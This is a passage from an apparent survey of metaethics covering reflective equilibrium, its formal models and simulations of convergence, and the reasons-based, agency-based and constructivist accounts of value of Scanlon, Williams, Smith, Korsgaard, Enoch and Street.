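Background theories could then help her choose. She might learn from psychologists that people respond much more strongly to suffering they can see. If that explains why judgement 2 seemed acceptable, she may come to distrust that judgement. But she might also be convinced by a theory that people owe more to those who share their institutions, and give up judgement 3 instead. Wide equilibrium gives her more considerations to draw on than narrow equilibrium does, but they may support different choices.

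### A formal model

Critics have long complained that "fitting together" is too vague to guide Nora. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) responds with a model that a computer can run. The model begins with a fixed list of sentences, their negations, and the logical relations among them. A person's *commitments*, *C*, are the sentences she accepts. Her *theory*, *T*, is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its *content* is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves. Her initial commitments are *C*₀.

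Beisbart and colleagues score each combination of commitments and theory by

*Z*(*C*, *T* | *C*₀) = α_A · *A*(*C*, *T*) + α_S · *S*(*T*) + α_F · *F*(*C* | *C*₀),

where the three weights are not negative and add up to 1. Each of the other terms is 1 minus the square of a measure of how far the person falls short:

- *Account*, *A*, is the fit between commitments and theory. She gets a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that she hasn't accepted. The shortfall is the total penalty divided by the number of sentences on the list, counting a sentence and its negation once.
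- *Systematicity*, *S*, rewards theories that get a lot out of a few principles. The shortfall is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- *Faithfulness*, *F*, measures how much of her starting point survives. She gets a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment she drops or reverses and none for adding new ones, and the total is again divided by the number of sentences.

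In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. They found that nearby weights gave the same results in those examples, but they do not claim that the method requires these numbers.

The person first picks the theory that scores best given her current commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes anything. She always stops eventually, because there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments and no step lowers her score. Her final combination may not have the highest possible score, since each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues call a state *full* reflective equilibrium only if it has the highest possible score and its theory entails all of her commitments and nothing else.

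The model leaves out some things that matter in real reflection. It treats all commitments as equally firm, so Nora's confidence in her commitment about the child in the pond couldn't give it extra weight. It also doesn't represent background theories separately, although Beisbart and colleagues suggest building them into the logical relations.

### Changing the weights changes the result

A four-sentence example from Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, is small enough to work through by hand. It uses cases that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous:

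1. A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

Suppose Nora starts by accepting the first three sentences. Sentence 4 would be an attractive principle because it entails 1 and 3, but it contradicts 2. She could adopt sentence 4 and conclude that diverting the trolley is wrong, or she could keep all three judgements, use each as a principle, and reject sentence 4.

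In both states her theory entails exactly what she accepts, so account is 1. If she adopts sentence 4, she has a single principle, so systematicity is 1. But she has reversed one of her judgements, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)², or 0.9375. If she keeps her judgements, faithfulness is 1. But her theory then needs three principles to entail four sentences, including the denial of sentence 4, so systematicity is 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75.

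| | Adopt sentence 4, reverse 2 | Keep 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.9375 | 1 |
| Score with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | **0.9938** | 0.9125 |
| Score with weights 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 0.9725 | **0.9750** |

Freivogel uses two sets of weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness. With the first set, Nora concludes that the bystander must let the five workmen die, while with the second she keeps her original view that he may divert the trolley. She has the same evidence and reasons equally well in both cases. Of these two states, the one with a single principle scores higher unless faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity.

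It is hard to say which result is better. The first gives Nora a real principle, but she has to give up a judgement she may have been very sure of. The second keeps everything she began with, but her theory merely repeats it. Giving more weight to faithfulness should help an idealisation procedure meet the authority requirement, because the result stays closer to the actual person, but it also preserves more of her mistakes.

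Even fixed weights sometimes allow more than one equilibrium. In one example from Beisbart and colleagues, a person starts with five consistent commitments and can choose between two principles that contradict each other. Each principle entails three of the commitments, contradicts another and implies nothing about the fifth. The resulting equilibria score equally well, so the computer picks one at random. Lonnie's choice between the monastery and the law might be similar, if both lead to coherent outlooks that preserve about as much of what he values now.

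### How often people would end up in the same place

Beisbart and colleagues first checked how well the process finds good states by simulating it from 500 random starting points with one set of seven sentences. In 95 per cent of cases, the process ended in a state with the highest possible score, and 75 per cent of those were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

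Freivogel ran much larger simulations to test whether people would agree. He generated 13,000 sets of logical relations among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. The sentences had no content, so the results concern only the logical structure of reflection.

Of these starts, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77 per cent) led to only one, no matter how the computer broke ties. Different starts agreed much less often. Freivogel found 2,444 pairs in which each start led to a single full equilibrium, and only 648 of those pairs (27 per cent) reached the same one.

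These figures leave out the 12,379 starts that never led to a full equilibrium. Freivogel argues that critics can't fairly blame the method for disagreement between people who haven't completed it. That is reasonable if we are asking what reflective equilibrium justifies, but less reassuring if we want to say what Nora would value on reflection, because the procedure has to give an answer for her even if hers is one of those starts.

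Freivogel also asked whether people who don't reach the same equilibrium at least get closer. The share of pairs that were compatible, meaning that someone could accept everything in both sets without contradiction, rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Some of this increase has little to do with agreement. Freivogel notes that a starting set that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with any other, and full equilibria never contradict themselves, so two people could become compatible because each has removed the contradictions in her own views. A separate measure of similarity also rose, from an average of 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical.

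The weights make a considerable difference to agreement between people, but hardly any to whether one person's starting point leads to one result:

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | One start, one equilibrium | Two starts, same equilibrium | Typical number of different equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 32 |
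| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 55 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of logical relations. With his main weights, in the second row, a median of 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, and they ended in a median of 22 different ones. He concludes that the method does not let "anything" go, which is true of whole outlooks but not of single judgements. In all 30 sets, every sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation to another, so someone who reflected without error from a different start could reject any given judgement.

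*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compares the original model with three variants. The results depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and the paper draws no general conclusion about which variant performs best. Freivogel expects worse results in realistic cases than in his own, because realistic cases involve far more than seven sentences and offer many more opportunities for ties.

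A different kind of model supports that expectation. In the simulations of Beisbart and colleagues, people can survey every combination of sentences before each step. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) instead simulates people who consider one case at a time, as real people usually do. Each simulated person has a rule made up of a central example and a limit on how much a case may differ from it. When the rule conflicts with her intuition about a new case, she can change the central example or the limit, ignore the intuition, or postpone the case.

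Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten. Unless the members had a great deal in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria. Giving them all the same first rule reduced the divergence, but even people with the same rule, the same intuitions and the same order of cases could reach different equilibria, because they could respond differently to the same conflict. For example, two people who want to maximise average well-being might both be appalled that eugenics could achieve this. If one revises the principle and the other decides to ignore her reaction, they will judge every later case by different rules. Having more intuitions made divergence more likely, since it created more conflicts to resolve.

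The groups did much better when their members shared almost everything, including how they tended to respond to conflicts, but Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are unlikely to be so similar. In a later model, summarised by Brun and colleagues, the two let people tell each other how they had classified each case. Groups that communicated more were more likely to agree on a rule. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes for consensus, but if Nora agrees with her friends because she used their verdicts to break her own ties, the result shows what she would think in their company, and she might have thought something else in another group.

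### Prejudices that already fit together

Brandt, whose therapy relied on facts, had little faith in coherence and complained that reflective equilibrium seems to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Suppose Victor believes only his compatriots' lives matter. He thinks he ought to rescue a drowning compatriot, may walk past a drowning foreigner, and owes nothing to children abroad. These judgements all follow from one principle, so Victor has no conflict like the one that forced Nora to give something up.

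The model gives the same result. If Victor's commitments are exactly the content of a theory with one principle, he scores 1 for both account and systematicity. He also scores 1 for faithfulness, because he hasn't changed anything. His total score is then 1 whatever the weights, and no other state can score higher, so he is in full reflective equilibrium before he starts to reflect.

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tests the related objection that the method is too conservative by comparing the model with two deliberately unambitious ways of revising one's views. One finds a minimal set of principles behind the initial commitments and accepts whatever follows from them. The other changes nothing unless the commitments are inconsistent, in which case it drops one at random. Across 11,250 simulated cases, the model did better than these baselines only with certain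 weights, generally those that strongly favored account and systematicity.

So the method can change people's views substantially, given suitable weights, but this doesn't answer Brandt. Freivogel's starting points were random, and random views are usually unsystematic. Victor's views are already systematic, and systematicity can't count against him, because "only my compatriots matter" is as simple as "everyone matters". A high weight on systematicity might even make someone with less systematic views more consistently prejudiced, by getting him to give up the one decent judgement that didn't fit.

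Defenders of wide equilibrium can reply that Victor has tested his views against too little, and that he should also consider what biologists know about human differences, what historians know about how nationalist beliefs spread, and what philosophers have said about why anyone's life matters. If he thinks foreigners matter less because they feel less pain, he will have to find another reason. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, likewise argue that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. They describe a tension between keeping one's starting views and pursuing epistemic goals that may lead away from them.

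This reply works for prejudices that rest on factual mistakes, which may be most of them. It is weaker if Victor simply cares about his compatriots and nobody else. He can accept all the biology and history, including an unflattering account of how he came to feel this way, and answer that everyone's feelings have a history. To change his view, a background theory would probably have to include a claim about whose lives matter. Victor would then weigh that theory against what he already thinks and might reject it.

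Another reply is to exclude Victor's prejudice from the starting set. Rawls's filter would do this if Victor held the prejudice only when angry or drunk, but he may hold it calmly, for decades, and sincerely want to judge well. Rawls also requires the *ability* to judge well, which Victor might lack. But if the evidence that he lacks it is that his judgments about foreigners are wrong, the filter relies on a view about what foreigners are owed and so fails the requirement of neutrality.

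According to Baumgaertner and Lassiter, the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath propose a stricter filter, in which people start from all and only the judgements they are *justified* in holding, not those that are merely considered. This would exclude Victor's prejudice if it is unjustified, but we need to know what makes a judgement justified before reflection begins. If coherence with his other judgements is enough, the prejudice gets through. Any other standard would largely determine the result, and would itself have to meet the requirement of neutrality.

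Some recent work looks for a standard that doesn't assume from the start that people like Victor are wrong. Brun and colleagues describe a paper in which Michael Schmidt leaves filters out of his minimal definition of reflective equilibrium and suggests that people may be able to justify filters by using the method itself. This avoids imposing an outside standard, but Victor would judge each proposed filter by how well it fits his other views, and might accept only those that leave his prejudice intact.

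Folke Tersman's proposal is more promising. He argues that when people discover that their peers reject one of their moral judgements, they can no longer treat it as a considered judgement, and so shouldn't start from it. Applying this rule doesn't require any assumption about foreigners or whose lives matter, and it would probably exclude Victor's prejudice, since many people as intelligent and well informed as he is reject it. But Victor could deny that these people are his peers in moral matters, on the grounds that they are wrong about foreigners. Tersman replies that people who disagree about some moral questions still agree about others, and can use this common ground to recognise each other as peers. The rule also applies to Victor's critics, who would have to set aside any judgement that enough of their own peers dispute. Tersman accepts that everyone would then start from fewer judgements,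 which makes it more likely that several equilibria would fit them equally well.

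## Deriving values from reasons or from agency itself

A person could know the facts, have consistent views and still care only about their compatriots. Anyone who thinks this is a mistake needs a standard that doesn't depend on what that person happens to care about. Some philosophers look for this standard in reasons. They hold that a thing is valuable if people have reason to value it, whether or not they actually value it. Others look for it in agency, the capacity to act on one's beliefs and desires, and argue that anyone who acts at all is committed to certain values.

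### The valuable as what there is reason to value

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that to call something valuable is to say that it has other features that give people reasons to respond to it in certain ways. If a seaside resort is quiet and has clean water, those features give someone a reason to vacation there. The fact that the resort is good isn't a further reason to go. Philosophers call this the buck-passing account because it shifts the source of reasons from a thing's value to its other features.

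Derek Parfit defended a similar account, and also thought that we have some reasons no matter what we want. In his view, everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even someone who doesn't mind the prospect. He could likewise say that Victor has a reason to rescue a drowning foreigner.

This account replaces the question of what is valuable with the question of what people have reason to value, which is just as hard. Anyone who doubts that foreigners' lives matter will also doubt that Victor has a reason to care about them. We could fit the account into the general schema by defining the idealisation procedure as "make Lonnie respond correctly to all his reasons". That definition doesn't name any valuable things, but nobody could carry out the procedure without already knowing what there is reason to value, and Lonnie's idealised attitudes would only track value, not determine it. This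 isn't a problem for Scanlon and Parfit, who don't try to explain reasons in terms of anything else, but the account doesn't provide a way to find out what is valuable.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) compares two accounts that explain value in terms of desire, Scanlon's and his own. For Scanlon, a thing is desirable if there is a reason to desire it, and that there is such a reason is not a natural fact that science could describe. For Smith, a thing is desirable if the desire for it is immune to reasoned criticism, and he hopes to explain reasoned criticism using only natural facts about truth, evidence and coherence. He therefore has to say what makes a desire open to criticism, whereas Scanlon can take the idea of a reason for granted.

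Reasons-based accounts also face the "wrong kind of reason" problem. Suppose a demon promises to cure Lonnie if Lonnie admires him. Lonnie then seems to have an excellent reason to admire the demon, yet the demon isn't admirable. The cure seems to be the wrong kind of reason, and these accounts need a way to exclude it.

Counting only reasons that come from facts about the demon doesn't exclude the benefits of admiring him, because it is a fact about the demon that he rewards his admirers. Parfit preferred to say that the cure is a reason to *want* to admire the demon and to try to bring this about, perhaps by dwelling on his talents, but not a reason to admire him. This is somewhat plausible, because Lonnie can't admire someone just for a reward, but he might begin to admire the demon if he learned that the demon had once risked his life for a stranger. But people often can't respond to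 good reasons, so Lonnie's inability doesn't prove that the reward gives him no reason to admire the demon. Another proposal is to count only the reasons that make admiration fitting, but this explains the admirable in terms of itself if admiration is fitting only when its object is admirable.

### Reasons that start from a person's motives

In *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams argues that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. He calls these internal reasons. An external reason would be one she had regardless of her motives, and Williams doubts that there are any.

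Williams takes his example from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because the men of the family have always been soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams holds that if nothing Owen cares about would lead him to join after sound deliberation, he has no reason to join, however much his family want him to.

As Kogelmann explains, Williams's challenge is that a reason must be able to explain what a person does. If the family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist because of it. He would need a motive to do so, and the tradition alone doesn't give him one. A defender of external reasons can answer that Owen would acquire the motive if he recognised the reason. Williams would ask how Owen could come to recognise it by reasoning, rather than just through family pressure, unless the reasoning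 started from something he already cared about. Parfit would reply that people can simply see that some things matter, so Williams's argument probably won't persuade anyone who agrees with Parfit.

Much depends on what counts as "sound" deliberation. To stay neutral, we must be able to identify flaws in deliberation without first deciding what the person should want for its own sake.

Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, a lecture he gave in 2018, describes several faults of this sort:

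- **Misrepresenting the world.** Even a fish can do this. If someone rigs its tank so that there seems to be food in an empty corner, it will swim there and stay hungry.
- **Forming beliefs badly.** A person who ignores some of the evidence is at fault even if she happens to reach the truth.
- **Not giving desires their proper weight.** Someone who cares more about his health than about pleasure may still eat an unhealthy dish because it smells so good. He takes effective means to pleasure, but doesn't satisfy his desires in proportion to their strength.
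- **Failing to use self-control.** Perhaps he could have resisted by picturing his mother's disappointment.

Each of these faults makes a person less likely to get what he wants, but none implies that he should want anything in particular for its own sake. Smith points out that someone can start or stop liking a flavour of ice cream without having any of these faults.

If "sound" means free from such faults, Williams's account is largely neutral. He also gives imagination a role, since a person may gain or lose a desire by vividly picturing what something would be like. Smith interprets this as a requirement of coherence, on which you should be disposed to bring something about if imagining it pleases you because of what it is like. This requirement doesn't favour any particular object of desire.

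Williams refuses to add prudence or morality to the list. He thinks that anyone who deliberates wants to get the facts and the reasoning right, but doesn't necessarily want to be moral. He therefore accepts that if a man treats his wife badly and none of his motives would lead him to treat her better, we can call him cruel, selfish or ungrateful, but we can't truthfully say that he has a reason to change.

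### Would fully rational people want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to avoid this conclusion. He thought that ordinary moral judgements claim to give everyone reasons, regardless of what they want, and he looked for such reasons without positing anything beyond the natural world. He started with standards much like those above and added that a person's desires should be general, unified and coherent. But, as Victor illustrates, very different sets of desires can meet these standards. Smith therefore added the condition that a thing is desirable only if *all* fully rational people would desire it.

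Smith used "all" to mean every possible rational being. If everyone who actually exists happened to want only pleasure, everyone in another possible world might still agree on something else. Smith thought that such an agreement would be too arbitrary to make pleasure valuable.

The condition is very demanding. If fully rational beings would not converge, then by Smith's definition nothing is desirable and nobody has a reason to do anything. Smith was optimistic about convergence because he thought that rational people's desires follow their beliefs about what is desirable, and that argument can improve those beliefs. He expected the influence of religion to decline and people to get better at critical thinking, which would make their moral views, and therefore their desires, more alike.

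Sobel replied in a 1999 paper that Smith had not given good reason to expect the desires of rational agents to converge. Convergence is hard to establish for matters of taste. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (Kirwin 2023) discusses Mark Schroeder's example of Ronnie, who loves dancing, and Bradley, who hates it. Dancing at a party gives Ronnie a reason to go and Bradley a reason to stay away. Neither seems mistaken, and it is hard to see why more reasoning would make their desires converge.

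Smith's answer to this kind of case was that Ronnie and Bradley could share a desire that people do what they enjoy, which would support Ronnie's going and Bradley's staying at home. Their tastes would then be part of their circumstances, and they could agree about what someone in either position should do. But Victor could say that his attachment to his compatriots is part of his circumstances too. Smith would need a rule for separating tastes we should accommodate from values we should correct, much as Lonnie-Plus needs one when he imagines himself in Lonnie's place.

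Kirwin thinks differences like Ronnie and Bradley's are compatible even with values that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. She imagines several people entering a professor's study. The janitor notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, while a botanist notices rare orchids on the windowsill. Everything they notice is really there, but their expertise affects what each of them sees. Kirwin suggests we can have expertise about value too, through temperament, upbringing or practice. When she came to like Mark Rothko's paintings, she felt that she could now see a depth they had always had, not just that her taste had changed.

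If she is right, people with different abilities might keep valuing different things without error, so a lack of convergence wouldn't show that there are no independent values. But she assumes that such values exist and doesn't try to prove it. She also allows for mistakes, as when a student sees small pink elephants among the plants. To tell whether Victor sees a value that others miss or only imagines one, we would need to know which values exist.

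In 2024, Smith concluded that his own argument for convergence had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on Singer and Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises carefully, finds grounds for rejecting them and reaches reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who thinks we should bring about as much well-being as possible, while Shcanlon thinks we should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If at least one of them started from bad premises, Smith could deny that both are ideal reasoners. But he can't define good premises as those that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to argue that such a truth exists.

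He once suggested that people who don't converge must be guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never explained how to recognise these faults without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach.

### Smith's new argument

Smith now wants an argument "from below", meaning one that doesn't start from anyone's moral beliefs. He begins with a version of Descartes's argument that he can't doubt his own existence. In his version, someone wonders whether she can know anything just by thinking, and tries to find out by attending to the question. She discovers that she exists. She has also acted, because she wanted to know something and did what she believed would help her find out. Smith concludes that we can know by reflection that we are agents. The rest of his argument goes roughly as follows.

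1. **Agents can be better or worse as agents.** Thomson, who made the trolley cases famous, noticed that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite, for example, is one that is successful at feeding off its host. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on them, and they can do this well or badly.

2. **An ideal agent does what she has reason to do, and does so robustly.** It isn't a fluke that she does it. She would also do it in a wide range of other circumstances.

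3. **We can use this to compare theories of reasons.** One theory is better than another if it explains at least as much while assuming less, or if its ideal agents would do what they have reason to do more robustly.

4. **Ideal agents are fragile on the Humean theory.** According to this theory, named after Hume, a person's reasons depend on the desires that she would have if they were general, unified and coherent. Her ideal version also knows how to satisfy them and has self-control. But she may want something today that will frustrate what she wants next year, and other people may get in her way. A Humean can imagine a world in which this never happens. Yet he can't criticise anyone for lacking the desires that would prevent it, provided that her desires are coherent.

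5. **Ideal agents are less fragile if they must have two further desires.** The first is that everyone should have the capacities to find out how to get what they want and to get it. The second is a desire not to interfere when others use these capacities, unless they are using them to interfere with someone else. Smith also supposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. If one of them lost the desire not to interfere, she would be open to criticism and could use self-control to make up for it.

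6. **The theory that requires these desires is therefore better than the Humean one.** It makes ideal agents more robust, and it doesn't posit anything beyond the natural world.

7. **If it is also the best theory overall, everyone has a reason to help others and not to interfere with them.** These reasons don't depend on what a person happens to want.

Smith leaves the argument that no third theory is better still for another occasion. If none is, Victor has a reason to save a drowning foreigner, because a foreigner is as much an agent as a compatriot.

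The step that adds other ideal agents is the most doubtful. If Victor has the two desires, they may stop him from undermining his own future plans, but other people could still undermine those plans unless they want not to interfere with him. It might suit Victor best if everyone else had this desire and he didn't. Smith avoids this result by requiring an ideal agent to live among other ideal agents. His own comparison with parasites counts against this requirement, since an excellent parasite doesn't need other excellent parasites around it and would probably feed better without them. Smith could reply that an agent who relies on dominating or avoiding others would fail if she became weaker or met someone stronger. That is true, but a Humean will deny that her vulnerability gives her a reason to help anyone else.

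A Humean could also question whether robustness is a good basis for choosing between theories. If the only thing anyone had reason to do was keep breathing, ideal agents would very robustly do what they had reason to do. Smith can reply that such a theory explains too little. But we also wouldn't expect a theory of a mountaineer's reasons to be better because it made her success more certain, since she may have reasons to do something that can easily go wrong.

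Even if the argument works, it settles much less than Smith hoped for in 1994. It would show that people have reasons to help and not to interfere, and otherwise to do whatever they want, but very little about how to weigh these reasons against each other. Nora couldn't use it to decide whether to spend €200 on saving a distant child. Smith suggests that people could agree on social rules to fill the gaps, or look for reflective equilibrium again, starting from the new argument's conclusions instead of the moral opinions they are most confident in. The second option would at least keep Victor's prejudice out of the starting set.

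Smith has also changed his mind about Ronnie and Bradley. He now thinks he was wrong to demand convergence on nonmoral matters, because people can decide how to live only if they are allowed to want different things.

### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard also argues from agency, but she starts from a person who already values something. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she tries to show that such a person is committed, perhaps without realising it, to valuing humanity. Her argument, simplified and applied to Nora, runs like this:

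1. Nora can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, she needs a reason.
2. What counts as a reason for her depends on how she thinks of herself. As a friend, she has a reason to visit someone in hospital, and as a doctor she has a reason to keep a patient's secrets. Korsgaard calls these descriptions *practical identities*.
3. Nora could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything.
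4. She needs some practical identity because she is a reflective being who can't act without reasons. This is what Korsgaard means by humanity.
5. So if Nora treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she has to treat her own humanity as valuable.
6. Reasons are not private. If Nora's humanity gives other people reasons, theirs gives her reasons too, so she has to value humanity in everyone.

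This result would apply to Victor as soon as he valued anything, without anyone having to tell him in advance that foreigners matter. He values his compatriots, so he would have to value humanity, and foreigners have as much of it as his compatriots do.

The last two steps are both open to question. A man may value his walking stick, which he needs only because he has a bad leg, without valuing the bad leg. Similarly, Nora may value being a friend, and need some such identity because she is reflective, without valuing her reflective nature. Korsgaard could answer that the leg only makes the stick useful, whereas Nora's own endorsement gives her identities their authority, so she can't respect the identities without valuing their source. This answer depends on Korsgaard's view that value comes from us, so someone who thinks friendship is valuable whether or not we endorse it has no reason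 to accept the answer.

Victor would probably resist the final step. He could accept that his own humanity gives him reasons and that a foreigner's humanity gives the foreigner reasons, but deny that either of them has to care about the other's reasons. Korsgaard argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't belong to just one person. But Victor can understand a drowning foreigner's reason for wanting a rope without sharing that reason.

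### Declining to be an agent

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that even if Smith or Korsgaard has found something that every agent is committed to, this wouldn't tell us why we should care. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever the argument says is essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that nobody can act without valuing humanity, he can reply that he is content to do something slightly different from acting. To answer him, she would need to give him a reason to be an agent, but her theory was supposed to explain where reasons come from.

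We can compare agency with a game. If you move a rook diagonally, you aren't playing chess properly, but that matters only if you have a reason to play chess rather than another game with the same pieces.

The usual reply is that nobody can opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess. Someone who asks why he should be an agent is already one, because he is trying to find something out and will presumably act on the answer. This is especially clear in Smith's version of Descartes's argument, where even wondering whether one exists is something one does.

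A critic can accept that we can't stop being agents and still deny that this gives the rules of agency any authority. A prisoner forced to play chess for the rest of his life can't leave the game, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to try to win.

Some philosophers defend the approach without relying on the claim that agency is inescapable. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a parent can have a reason to feed her child even if she had no reason to become a parent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) holds that philosophers have greatly overestimated Enoch's objection because both sides have misunderstood where agency's standard gets its authority.

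The comparison with parents shows that Enoch asks for too much if he requires a reason to be an agent before there can be any other reasons. But we find the comparison convincing because we already think that parents should feed their children, whereas it is disputed whether the standard of agency gives anyone reasons.

A more serious difficulty for Smith is that Victor doesn't have to opt out of agency. He can't avoid having some desires and acting on beliefs about how to satisfy them, but he already does that very well. Smith's two desires belong to an *ideal* agent, and an agent who isn't ideal is still an agent, just as a badly adapted parasite is still a parasite. The unavoidable part of agency seems to have too little content to determine what Victor should value, and he can reject the part with more content and still act. Korsgaard would disagree, since she thinks that even minimal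 reflective agency commits him to valuing humanity. Her reply to Enoch therefore depends on the last two steps of her argument.

### A standpoint with a form but no required content

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that value depends on the standpoint of people who value things, but denies that this standpoint requires anyone to value humanity. Both are constructivists: they think truths about reasons are built from people's evaluative attitudes and don't exist independently of them. Many philosophers define constructivism in terms of a procedure. Rawls, for example, uses one to construct principles of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* notes that his procedure treats people as free and equal, so someone who doesn't yet see people that way could object that it assumes too much. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street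 (2010) argues that the procedural definition is inadequate and defines constructivism in terms of a practical standpoint instead.

A practical standpoint is the point of view of someone who takes some things to be good, bad, required or worth doing. According to Street, a claim about Nora's reasons is true if it follows from her practical standpoint together with the facts that aren't about value. Mitchell (2023) points out in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that this leaves Nora plenty of room for error. She may have the facts wrong, or fail to notice what her own values imply.

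The standpoint has a form because some combinations of attitudes don't amount to valuing. Suppose that Nora says she has overwhelming reason to catch the last train, knows that she must leave now to catch it, and insists that she has no reason to leave. Street would say that if Nora is fully aware of all this, she doesn't really judge that she has reason to catch the train, rather than that she makes this judgement and then breaks a rule of rationality. Since the rule connecting ends and means only describes what it is to take something to be a reason, Street doesn't need a separate argument that people should follow it. But the rule applies equally to someone who wants to catch the train to rob the passengers.

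Street therefore thinks that what people have reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with. Korsgaard's conclusion about humanity would be true for some people, perhaps nearly everyone, but only because of their other values.

She tests this view on people whose values are coherent but very strange. One is Parfit's man with future Tuesday indifference, who cares about his pleasures and pains as most people do, except those on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony on a Tuesday than a slight pain on a Wednesday. Parfit used him to argue that some desires are irrational even when they involve no factual mistake. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), an online reply to Street, reports that she distinguishes two ways of understanding him. If his preferences change at midnight, he wakes on Tuesday horrified by the painful operation he has booked, and his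 earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. If he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday, he doesn't mind the operation even while it is happening. Street thinks he seems irrational largely because we imagine the change at midnight. If we imagine someone who never minds pain on a Tuesday, he still seems very odd, but it is harder to say what mistake he has made. The reply argues for a third interpretation.

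The other test case is Caligula, an example Street takes from Gibbard. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, his values fit together perfectly, and nothing else he cares about gives him a reason to avoid cruelty. Street's view implies that he has most reason to torture people for fun.

Most people at first think a theory with this implication must be wrong. Mitchell, who defends the theory, describes a similar character who has reason to creep up on people at night and slash them to pieces. He distinguishes people like this, whose values are opposed to ours, from people who are indifferent to others. An indifferent man might have no reason to save a drowning child even if he would lose nothing by doing so.

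Mitchell also tentatively proposes changing the theory to count only the values a person holds during "peak experiences". For example, someone watching the sun rise from the top of Kilimanjaro may feel a boundless love for every conscious creature. If Caligula had an experience like that, he might have a reason to be kind under this version of the theory. But he might feel the same exaltation while watching a city burn, and Victor might feel it at a military parade. We could exclude these experiences only by deciding which values a peak experience should lead to.

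Street keeps the original theory and tries to make its implication easier to accept by asking us to be careful about whom we are imagining. The real Caligula was a human being who presumably loved some people, wanted others to admire him and feared being killed, so he probably had reasons of his own to be less cruel. Someone with no such attachments would be more like an alien than like any tyrant in history, and our intuitions about human beings may be a poor guide to him.

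According to a reader's comment on a post by exapologist (2013), part of her answer is to set aside our linguistic intuitions about strictly moral reasons, which may differ from a person's overall reasons. We can then say that what Caligula does is monstrous and morally wrong, and still accept that he has most reason to do it. Williams says something similar about the man who mistreats his wife.

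We also don't need Caligula's agreement before we act against him. We value the people he would torture, and that gives us as strong a reason to stop him as we could want. If someone still finds the theory intolerable because it doesn't make Caligula irrational, Street can answer that proving him irrational wouldn't protect his victims, since by hypothesis he wouldn't care about being irrational.

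## Whether the choice of idealising conditions already presupposes values

Caligula passes every test of knowledge and coherence that Street sets, so an idealising theory that uses only those tests can imply that he has most reason to torture people. Someone who can't accept this could also require the idealised Caligula to be kind. The theory would then give a more comfortable answer, but only because whoever added the requirement already thinks cruelty is bad. Most idealising subjectivists would regard that as cheating. Yet they require information, calm, vivid imagination or consistency, and the choice of these conditions may also presuppose views about what is valuable.

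In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch, who later invented the shmagent, argues that most subjectivists have no good reason to impose any conditions at all.

### Repairing a watch

We have good reason to clean a watch and change its battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. Enoch asks us to imagine instead that it is three o'clock whenever his watch reads three. Then, as Sobel quotes him, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". A new battery might change the time but couldn't make the watch more accurate.

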